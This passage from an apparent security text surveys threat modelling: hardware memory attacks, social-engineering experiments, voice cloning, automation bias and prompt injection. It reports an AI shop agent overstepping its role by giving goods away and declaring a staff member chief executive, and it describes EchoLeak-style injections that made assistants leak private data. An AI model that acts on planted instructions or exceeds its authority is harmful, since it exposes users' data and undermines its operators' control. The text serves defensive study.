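In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech demonstrated *TEE.fail*, an attack on encrypted server memory. They placed a device between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted traffic. According to SC Media, the attack exploits deterministic encryption on Intel and AMD chips. The same data at the same memory location always encrypts to the same value, so an observer can recognise values without decrypting them.

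The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under 1,000 dollars. The researchers say earlier work estimated about 170,000 dollars for a comparable set-up. A wealthy state could have paid either sum, so the lower price matters mostly because poorer attackers, such as a dishonest technician, can also afford the equipment.

The attack requires software access as well as money. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it takes three minutes, but the attacker must also have compromised the kernel, the core of the server's operating system. A burglar would need a second, quite different attack to do that. The data centre's operator, one of the parties that confidential computing should protect customers from, may already control the kernel.

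The researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, relies on these systems. With a stolen key, an attacker can run a customer's AI model without any protection while the attestation still looks genuine. If the customer checks only that the signature is genuine, the attacker might not even need to break in anywhere, because he could presumably use a key from a server he owns to sign an attestation for another machine.

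Two similar attacks from the month before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on an older type of memory. Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither intends to issue a fix. Schneier argues that such attacks shouldn't be dismissed for needing physical access, because this is "exactly the threat model" that the technology is supposed to cover. He seems right, at least where customers rent machines because they believe the owner can't read their data. For now, such customers depend on locks, guards and the honesty of staff at the data centre.

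### Memory faults from a user account

Some attacks on hardware do not require physical access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so intensively that bits in neighbouring rows change value. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show that this works on a graphics processor's memory, using an Nvidia A6000. The program ran with ordinary user privileges. Where several customers take turns on one processor, a malicious customer could use this attack to alter another's data.

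The paper reports at most eight flipped bits, but SecurityWeek reports that a single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. One bit can do this because computers store a model's numbers in a form similar to scientific notation, where some bits hold the exponent. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. A number that large can dominate everything the model calculates afterwards.

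An accuracy of 0.1 per cent is no better than guessing on the usual ImageNet test, in which a model sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The attack is therefore sabotage, and people would probably notice it quickly. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could make a face-recognition gate accept one particular stranger.

Nvidia confirmed the findings and referred customers to error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair flips. Customers are much better off than they were with TEE.fail, because they have a defence they can switch on. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack requires no special equipment, only an account on the same processor as the victim, so a company that doesn't share its processors has largely closed this path.

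### What being there buys

An attacker who is physically present can reach inputs that no message from outside can. The gate computer may have no internet connection, but its camera must still capture whoever walks up. Encryption protects data crossing a network, but TEE.fail worked because the researchers could observe the memory directly.

Being in the right place can also count as permission. A laptop could connect through the meeting-room socket at the pharmaceutical company because the laptop was in the building, and people at Twente opened doors for students who were already in the corridor. Software designers make the same assumption when they let anyone on the office network use a service without a password.

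An intruder risks being caught. He can be in only one place at a time, and people may recognise him on a second visit. At the Twente success rate, a thief would fail about once for every laptop he stole. Stickers and written signs that mislead a car or robot are less risky to use, because the attacker can be far away when it arrives.

A short visit is most useful to an attacker if it gives him something he can use later from a distance, such as a device on the network or an attestation key. Either can be harder to notice than the theft of a laptop, because nothing is visibly missing. If a guard finds a stranger in a meeting room and escorts him out, somebody should also check the network sockets there for planted devices.

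## People and procedures

The cost table for the office entrance gives someone posing as a visitor a 0.7 chance of getting past the guard. The actual probability depends on both the guard and the procedure he follows. A red team can start with the procedure, because studying it doesn't require deceiving anyone.

### Mapping a procedure

For each request that could bring an attacker closer to the goal, the team writes down who may approve it, on what evidence and through which channel. It also records what staff do when the normal route fails. An invented map for the office might begin like this:

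| Request | Who approves it | Evidence | Channel | When the normal route fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor badge | Guard | Name on the visitor list | In person | The name is missing, and the guard decides for himself |
| Replacement for a lost badge | Guard | Staff photograph on his screen | In person | The screen is down, and a colleague vouches for the person |
| New photograph in the staff database | Personnel officer | Request from the employee's manager | Email | The manager is away, and somebody asks on his behalf |
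| New password | IT helpdesk | Employee number | Telephone | The caller doesn't have the number and is in a hurry |

The last column usually takes the most work, because written procedures tend to describe what people do when everything goes right. Asking the guard what he did the last time somebody lost a badge will probably get a better answer than asking him what the rule is.

An attacker can often choose to be handled as an exception to a procedure. Suppose a helpdesk asks anyone who wants a new password for their employee number. Of every 100 callers, 99 know their number, and a stranger has a 2 per cent chance of supplying a correct one. The other caller has left his number at home, so the helpdesk judges him by how he sounds, and a stranger would pass that check half the time. If the two checks are weighted by how often the helpdesk uses them, a stranger's average chance of getting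 through is about 2.5 per cent. But a stranger will claim that he left his number at home, so the attack tree should use a probability of 0.5.

The team also needs to trace each piece of evidence to its source. The guard compares the visitor's story with the visitor list, but if the AI assistant took the booking from the visitor's own email, the visitor supplied both, and the list doesn't independently confirm the story. The caller who obtained a password in Eligible Receiver 97 likewise supplied the only evidence that he worked in IT.

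*Illusion of Presence* (Khan, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the roles that impostors commonly play in person: executives or auditors, helpdesk or IT staff, and couriers, technicians or contractors. A team could go through the map once for each role, since an executive can press for an exception while a contractor mostly needs somebody to open a door.

### Keys and telephone calls

*The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015) describes one of several deception experiments that Jan-Willem Bullée ran on staff at the University of Twente. Following a script, 31 people playing offenders visited 118 employees in their offices and asked for their office keys. A randomly chosen half of the employees had received a warning about such tricks beforehand. Of those without the warning, 62.5 per cent handed over their keys, compared with 37.0 per cent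 of those with it.

With about 60 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be between 8 and 43 percentage points. Half of the offenders also used authority to persuade their targets, but this had no significant effect. That is mildly reassuring about impostors who pose as executives, though a student reading from a script may not convey much authority.

Given these figures, 0.7 seems to have been a reasonable guess for an unwarned guard, and a warning may change little. The booking path costs 6,400 per success if the attacker's chance of getting past the guard is 0.625, and about 10,800 if it is 0.37. The disguise costs 27,800, so the booking path stays the cheapest. Having the guard telephone the host did change the ranking, because it gave him evidence that the visitor had not supplied.

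Asking staff how they would behave is a poor substitute for testing them. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary of his research, describes a survey in which only 3 per cent of Dutch academics said they would hand their office key to a stranger. In the experiments, 59 per cent did. Nobody in the survey expected to install software at the request of an unknown caller, but 40 per cent of the employees in the experiments did.

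In a separate experiment, reported in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students telephone 48 researchers at Twente, claim that the researchers' computers were sending spam, and ask them to download and run a program to fix it. One or two weeks before the calls, some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder.

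| Group | Ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered no warning | 12 of 26 | 46% |
| Warned one week earlier | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Warned two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 | 55% |

If these shares are right, the warning worked very well for a week but had stopped working after two. However, the drop at one week is based on 11 people. The paper's test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference between the unwarned group and the one-week group, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.06 on the same counts.

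Bullée and colleagues also counted anyone who couldn't remember the material as unwarned, so the warned groups contain only people who had paid some attention to it. This probably makes the warning look more effective, but it also makes the two-week result more striking, because those people remembered the leaflet and still did what the caller asked. According to CREST, the benefit also disappeared over time in the key experiment.

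A team should therefore use the unwarned figure for a human step unless it knows that staff have just had a warning. For example, if a company warns its staff once a quarter, the warning would help in only one week in thirteen. On Bullée's figures, a caller who picks a random day would succeed about 43 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent with no warnings. An attacker who knows when the campaign takes place can wait for it to pass.

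### Memory sticks on a campus

The road apple in the Portunes example depends on an employee plugging in a memory stick. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues measured how often people plug in sticks they find, in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016). In April 2015 they left 297 sticks in car parks, corridors, classrooms and other places on a University of Illinois campus. The sticks ran no code automatically, but their files contained a link to an image on the researchers' server, which recorded when somebody opened a file.

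People took away 290 of the sticks (98 per cent) and opened files on 135 (45 per cent). The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had plugged in the other 155 without opening a file, so they put the success rate between 45 and 98 per cent. Somebody connected the first stick within six minutes, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours.

Labels such as "confidential" made no clear difference. Sticks with a return address worked less often than plain ones, 29 per cent against 45, although the difference could be due to chance. Tischer and colleagues think that people mostly wanted to find the owner and that a return address gave them another way to do it. Of the finders who answered a survey, 68 per cent said they wanted to find the owner and 18 per cent mentioned curiosity. Yet nearly half of the people who found a stick with personal files opened a holiday photograph first, although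 the stick also held a CV that could have identified the owner.

If each USB stick has a 45 per cent chance of having a file opened, an attacker who drops five has about a 95 per cent chance that somebody opens a file on at least one. The chance of reaching a company's network is lower, because many people who find a stick on a campus will use their own laptops at home. The team therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance that a stick is plugged into a computer that matters. A company can reduce that chance by blocking unknown sticks on its computers and giving staff a place to hand in lost property.

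### Phishing at a hospital

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with much better statistics than the others. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation in California, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months. It randomly divided them into a control group and four groups that received different kinds of training. Employees who clicked the phishing link saw a training page, or an ordinary error message if they were in the control group.

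The wording of the phishing email affected how many employees fell for it far more than the training did. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent fell for one about holiday policy. Across all the messages, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who were overdue for it.

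One reason is that few people took in the training. Over half of visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24 per cent of users formally completed it. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later message, but people who finish such exercises may already be more careful.

The student thesis *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time* reports more favourable results. It combined experiments from 2015 to 2021 and found a medium effect, with an average difference of half a standard deviation. But Ho and colleagues point out that many positive results in this field come from laboratories or studies without a true control group. People can also appear to have learned when the emails later in a programme are easier to spot.

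Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) reports on a European holding company where a researcher thought compulsory training after a successful attack worked much better than periodic presentations. Compulsory training would at least stop people from closing the training page. New employees there also made many of the mistakes until they finished their courses, so an attacker might look for announcements of recent hires.

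By the end of the hospital study, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once. The overall click rate was about 13 per cent per message. If everybody had been equally likely to click, about 64 per cent would have clicked at least once, so the clicks did not come mainly from a small gullible group. A company probably can't solve the problem by finding and retraining the employees who click most often.

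The benefit of training depends on how many people the attacker can target. If he needs one click from any of 30 employees, training that cuts the click rate from 13.8 to 12.1 per cent lowers his chance of success from about 99 to 98 per cent, assuming that nobody reports the email in time. If he needs the one person who can edit the staff photographs, his chance with a single email could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3. *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (University of Twente, 2017) reports that personalising a phishing email made it 50 per cent more effective in Bullée's research. *Experimental social engineering* (University of Twente, 2017) gives the size of that email experiment as 593 people.

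These values cover only the human step. The hospital set its mail filter to let the test emails through, and it counted a click as a failure even though a real attacker might still have needed a password. The team therefore has to multiply these values by the chance that a real attack email arrives and by the chance that a click is enough for the attack to succeed.

### Cloned voices and faces

Staff have long treated a familiar voice as evidence of identity. Impostors used to need a talent for mimicry, or had to pose as somebody the target had never heard. They can now clone a voice using a recording and some software, and reuse the clone in any number of calls.

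In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain and mentioned a secret transaction. He suspected phishing, but a video call with what looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues removed his doubts. All of them were fake, and he made 15 transfers totalling about 25 million US dollars. On a procedure map, he had asked for more evidence and received it through a channel that the attackers controlled.

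In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. Colleagues may do better with a voice they hear every day, though perhaps not over a bad phone line.

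A live telephone conversation also helps an attacker because people feel pressure to answer at once, without the time to think that an email allows (Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson). The displayed number gives them little protection, because a caller can fake it. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, a 2019 study modelled on the memory-stick experiment, found faked numbers extremely effective.

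Calling back on a known number still works against all of this. The employee hangs up and dials a number from the company directory, never one from the message. Even a perfect copy of the manager's voice is then useless unless the attacker can also answer the manager's phone. The guard's call to the host works for the same reason. The company needs to protect its directory, since anyone who can edit it can redirect these calls.

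Requiring two people to approve a large payment also helps, provided that each gets the evidence separately. Two approvers in the same fake video call are no better than one. With a compulsory delay before a new bank account receives money, an attacker gains nothing by making the request seem urgent, and a genuine manager can usually accept the wait.

The procedure also has to cover calls that nobody answers. If the rule is to call the manager back and the manager is on a plane, a helpful employee may decide that the video call was good enough. The procedure can prevent this by naming a deputy in advance or requiring staff to hold the payment, though a few real payments will then go out late. Training staff to spot fakes seems less worthwhile, since the fakes keep improving and the benefit of a warning may last only days.

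### The person who checks the AI

Many organisations have a person review an AI model's output before anyone acts on it. The reviewer is part of the system, so the threat model needs an estimate of how likely an attacker is to get a mistake past them. This estimate should be based on how often the reviewer misses the model's mistakes rather than on their usual error rate, because an attacker who has fooled the model meets the reviewer only when the model is wrong.

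Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82 and 45 per cent.

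The radiologists were choosing among several categories, so some of these errors may have been small. But the pattern matters for an attack tree. If an attacker can fool the model half the time and the analyst assumes that the reviewer errs 20 per cent of the time, the estimated chance of success is 10 per cent. If the reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the model's wrong suggestions, the chance is 40 per cent. The review still helps, but much less than the first calculation suggests.

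Workload makes this worse. A guard who confirms 200 bookings a day sees about 4,000 a month, and perhaps one of them is false. To catch it, he would have to stay suspicious through thousands of correct bookings, each of which gives him another reason to trust the list. He would probably do better checking ten unusual bookings a day, if the software can select them without missing the false one.

An unclear handover can mean that nobody performs a check. The guard may assume that the assistant has confirmed a booking with the host, while whoever set up the assistant assumed that the guard would do so. The procedure map should list one person for each check and what that person must look at. "A human reviews the booking" is too vague, because the human might read only the assistant's summary.

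*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and its research partners, treats human oversight as something that itself needs securing.

### An AI shopkeeper

AI agents can also be targets of persuasion. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic put a version of its Claude model, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. Claudius set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers through the workplace chat program Slack. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes".

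Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that for the second phase the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. The company also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved.

Cash was still a weak control. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic explains that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. If two independent approvers each wrongly accept 30 per cent of bad requests, only 9 per cent get past both, but the figure stays at 30 per cent if the second always agrees with the first.

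During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, Claudius also accepted, without evidence, one employee's claim that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a colleague's suggestion. It then announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

Forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. It had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, instead of promising something at once. That made its offers slower and more expensive, but more realistic. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, which makes an agent behave like a friend who wants to be nice. The employees at Twente who handed over their keys may also have wanted to be nice.

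### Seventy journalists

The Wall Street Journal installed the shop in its newsroom in November 2025. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, describes the three-week trial in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version of Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could write to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat.

One journalist exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius over several hours and persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine. Claudius announced a day of free goods. Another journalist made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking the rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set all the prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

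The second version used a newer model and had Seymour Cash as its superior, and it resisted for a while. The journalist from the 140-message exchange then forged board papers that suspended Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news on to Cash, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free again.

A procedure map of the shop would have exposed this weakness. Cash could approve or stop a price change, but neither agent could independently check who sat on the board. The forged papers arrived through the same chat as every other request, much as the fake colleagues in Hong Kong appeared on the same call as the request for money. Even a convincing forgery would have been useless under a rule that only Anthropic's partner Andon Labs could change the shop's purpose, through a channel closed to customers.

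The trial has limits as evidence. Anthropic said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it gives to customers, and suggested that the long conversations had filled the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The journalists knew they were meant to test the shop and risked nothing by trying. Nobody counted the failed attempts, so the success rate per message is unknown. The models date from 2025, and a newer one might well reject the made-up rule. The trial does show that good behaviour with a handful of users was a poor guide to what would happen with 70.

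### People and models as targets

An impostor usually gets one chance in person, but the journalists could try Claudius as many times as they wanted. The earlier formula for repeated messages, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assumes that attempts are independent, whereas the 140 messages belonged to one continuing argument. In that case, p may rise as the model builds on its earlier concessions. Limiting the length of each conversation and the number one person can start would hamper both long arguments and repeated separate attempts.

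People also learn from experience, as a guard does after turning away a false visitor, but the hospital study suggests that an organisation shouldn't count on much of that learning lasting. A model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its operator stores it. Claudius improved mainly because Anthropic changed its instructions and tools.

On the other hand, people get tired. A guard is an easier target at the end of a night shift than at nine in the morning, while a model's attention doesn't depend on the hour. In Anthropic's office, the human attackers tired first. Employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, which is partly why the company turned to the newsroom. A month without incidents may therefore mean only that nobody is trying, and an attacker who uses software to write his messages won't lose interest.

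Using copies of one AI model as guards makes a larger difference. If ten offices each have their own guard, and a story has a 10 per cent chance of working on each guard, independently of the others, an attacker who tries it everywhere gets into one office on average and has about a 65 per cent chance of getting into at least one. If the guards are instead ten copies of one AI assistant, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the story works on that model, the average is still one office, but the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of getting into none and a 10 per cent chance of getting into all ten. He may also be able to rent the same model and practise on it first, so that none of his failed attempts happen at the offices.

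Using copies of the same assistant also helps the defender. Once a company has found the trick, it can change the instructions or permissions of all ten assistants in an afternoon, whereas ten guards each need to hear about it and remember it. For the booking assistant, the most useful change is probably to its permissions, so that a name reaches the visitor list only after the host confirms it from a staff account. A stranger who persuades the assistant can then only get it to send the host a message.

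## Software around the model

Ordinary software, rather than the AI assistant, would enforce the rule that a host must confirm each booking. To find where else such rules belong, a team can follow one request through the application. At each point, the team asks who can write data there and what the next component assumes about that data.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the booking assistant to read the mail from tomorrow's visitors and put everyone who has confirmed on the list. The application collects the relevant mail and combines it with the employee's request and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The model reads it all and produces a tool call, a structured request such as "add this name to the list". Other software checks whether the assistant's account is allowed to do this and, if so, adds the name and records the action.

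| Point | Who can write to it | What the next component assumes |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Any employee, or somebody with a stolen account | The employee wants this |
| Retrieved mail | Anyone who knows the address | The mail is only information about visits |
| System prompt | The company's developers and their software supplier | The model will put these instructions first |
| Model | Its maker, and whoever supplied its training data | The output answers the employee's request |
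| Tool call | The model, and so anyone whose text it has read | The employee would approve of the call |
| Permission check | The IT department, which sets the rules | A permitted call is a legitimate one |
| Action (a new name on the list) | The assistant's account | The guard assumes that somebody approved the visit |
| Log | The application | An investigator assumes that the record is complete |

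The permission check is the weak point here because the assistant's account is allowed to add names, so the call passes whether the instruction came from the employee or from a stranger's email. No component has malfunctioned. Microsoft's guidance page *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary and says many teams find that AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries.

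The log is only useful if it records which mail was in the prompt when the model made the call. Otherwise an investigator can see that the assistant made a booking but can't trace it to the stranger. Even a complete log may go unread. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that an agent's logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect, and that most users look only at its final answer. A full log also contains any private information the model has read, so the company has to protect the log too.

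### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection resembles an older flaw called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next one. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter intended the CV only as data, but the model processes it as tokens that affect the prediction, just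 as it does the recruiter's instruction.

Developers can train a model to give the operator's instructions more weight, or mark the CV as outside material. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does. David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Software outside the model must therefore enforce any boundary that has to hold every time.

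### When a fooled model does harm

If a model that summarises public web pages for one reader follows a stranger's instructions, it may do little damage beyond producing a bad summary. The software developer Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

Theft needs all three, but sabotage and false bookings don't. Let U mean that the model reads untrusted text, P that it can read private data, S that it can send something out, and A that it can take a harmful action directly. The condition for serious harm is then roughly

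U ∧ ((P ∧ S) ∨ A)

which is a small attack tree. If the booking assistant can see staff calendars and reply to visitors, it satisfies the first branch, and its access to the visitor list satisfies the second. Taking away its ability to send mail would protect the calendars but wouldn't stop a false booking.

Each lettered condition can be met in ways that are easy to miss. Untrusted text includes calendar invitations, shared documents and the names of attached files. A program can also send data out without sending a message. When it loads a picture from a website, the site's owner can see the address it requested, and that address can contain the data.

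### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this information by sending one email. Ravia (2025) describes the attack for Aim in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker didn't need an account at the target company, and the employee didn't have to click on anything.

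The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover. Copilot retrieved it along with internal material, followed the email's instructions and put private data into a link to outside content. The employee's chat window loaded that content automatically, and the request carried the data to the attacker. The attack got past several controls, each of which relied on a false assumption.

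| Control | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| Filter for injected instructions | Such instructions look as if they are meant for an AI. These looked like a request to the employee |
| Filter for outside links | The filter recognises every way of writing a link |
| List of sites the chat window may contact | An approved site will not pass a request on to an unapproved one. A Microsoft service did |
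| References to sources in the answer | Copilot will name the email it used. The email asked it not to |

Multiplying the failure rates of several controls is misleading when an attacker can get around them separately. If each of the first three controls independently stopped 90 per cent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But the researchers worked on one control at a time until they had a way around it, and an attacker who can practise on his own copy of a product can do the same.

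The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and any files Copilot had fetched. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before it became public in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

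Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Copilot now removes some links and images from outside email, and that the patches reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of such email. These changes block this attack path and some similar ones, but the model still reads email and instructions in one stream.

Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a product. That could be true only of attacks that need no click, and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak to steal a customer's data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that also let an attacker collect data from a victim's inbox through a malicious email, but the attack required the victim to click a link. Willison had seen variants of the attack in a dozen products.

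A later case, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request that sent the data out came from the research agent on OpenAI's side. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes, the victim's browser and company monitoring might therefore contain no trace of the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after it was reported.

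### A hundred products at Microsoft

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest published account of what such testers find. It draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team between 2021 and October 2024. The team starts from a harm that a product could cause and works backwards to how it could happen, as STPA-Sec does. It also plays the part of ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

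Bullwinkel and colleagues' second lesson is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system." In one operation, a vision-language model usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers overlaid the same kind of instruction on an image. They also cite a study of 100 web pages suspected of deceiving a phishing detector. The pages' makers had used methods such as cropping, masking and stretching a logo.

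Another operation combined several simple steps. The testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script that called those functions and sent out private user data. They would have missed the last step if they had tested only the model, and the first two if they had tested only the ordinary software.

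Some of the flaws were outside the model. Weiss and colleagues, cited in the review, reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the tokens sent over the network. Training the model better wouldn't have helped, because the leak came from how the service transmitted its answers.

The review supports testing whole systems, but it gives no success rates for simple and sophisticated methods, and the team chose its five case studies itself. Most commercial products also don't give outsiders the access that gradient methods need, so the comparison partly reflects which attacks are possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues say attackers prefer simple attacks because they take little effort. If so, attackers will move to more elaborate methods when the simple ones stop working, and recent measurements suggest that this shift has begun.

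### Parts from outside

An AI application contains many components that its operator didn't make. In one of Microsoft's case studies, a service that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library. A specially made video could make the service send requests to internal systems that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The developers updated the library and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The isolation also limits the damage from flaws in FFmpeg that nobody has found yet.

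Some model file formats can contain program code that runs when somebody loads the file, while others hold only numbers. A company can refuse formats that allow code and check that a download matches the publisher's original. These steps protect it against a file that somebody has swapped, but not against a publisher who trained the model on poisoned data.

Some data sources are harder to clean up than others. A company can delete a false document that an attacker plants in a collection the assistant searches. But if the document was in the training data, deleting it leaves the model unchanged, and the company may have to retrain or replace the model.

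A connector, which links the model to a service such as a calendar, can contain ordinary software flaws. Its supplier also usually writes the tool description that goes into the prompt, and can use it to give the model instructions. An automatic update can change the description after the company has reviewed it.

Choosing a model is also a supply decision. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose weights anyone can download: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each resisted the attack in only 1 per cent of scenarios, despite scoring high on ordinary tests of ability. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, did no better, so a company can't judge resistance by whether a model is open or by how capable it seems.

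OWASP ranks supply-chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth in its 2026 list for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection is still first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking reflects practitioners' concern more than a count of losses.

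### Defences and what they cost

**Least privilege** means giving the assistant only the access it needs for its current task. David C recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Portunes already treats delegated tasks this way, and the rule would stop the stranger's false booking.

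When a prompt contains text from several people, the strict version of the rule leaves the model with only the permissions they all share. This would have stopped EchoLeak, because a stranger has no right to read internal files. But it would also have stopped Copilot from answering questions such as "Does the client's email agree with our contract?", which is the kind of question people buy it for.

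**Separating untrusted content** can be as simple as putting markers around outside text. The markers make attacks harder, but they work only if the model follows them. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. In a stronger design, a model with no access to tools reads the mail and fills in a form with a name, a date and a host. Ordinary software then checks the form and passes it on. The attacker can still give a false name but can't add a new kind of command. The company loses any information that doesn't fit the form, such as a visitor's note that he uses a wheelchair.

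**Confirmation** requires a person to approve a tool call before the system acts on it. Like any human review, it works badly if the person sees only the assistant's summary or has too many requests to check. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists slower responses, extra development work and the burden of logging, review and approval among the trade-offs, but gives no figures. It recommends confirmation for high-risk actions, which seems sensible if the company classes few actions as high-risk.

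A team can also **assume that the model will be fooled** and ask what happens next. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. In the office example, the team would treat the stranger as if he could operate the assistant's tools himself, so a visitor's badge shouldn't open the server room even if the booking looks convincing.

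Microsoft similarly advises teams to decide early what the system must never do. It also objects to ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a very large service. This seems mainly a reason to count failures per day instead of per interaction. A better objection is that attackers deliberately look for the one input in a million that causes the failure and then use it repeatedly. Microsoft would rank risks by impact and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

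### What still gets through

Published success rates for defences have been unreliable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. For the majority, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, mostly because they had tested with fixed or weak attacks.

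In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 human attackers made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if it also stayed hidden from the user. However, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably do worse with a single message.

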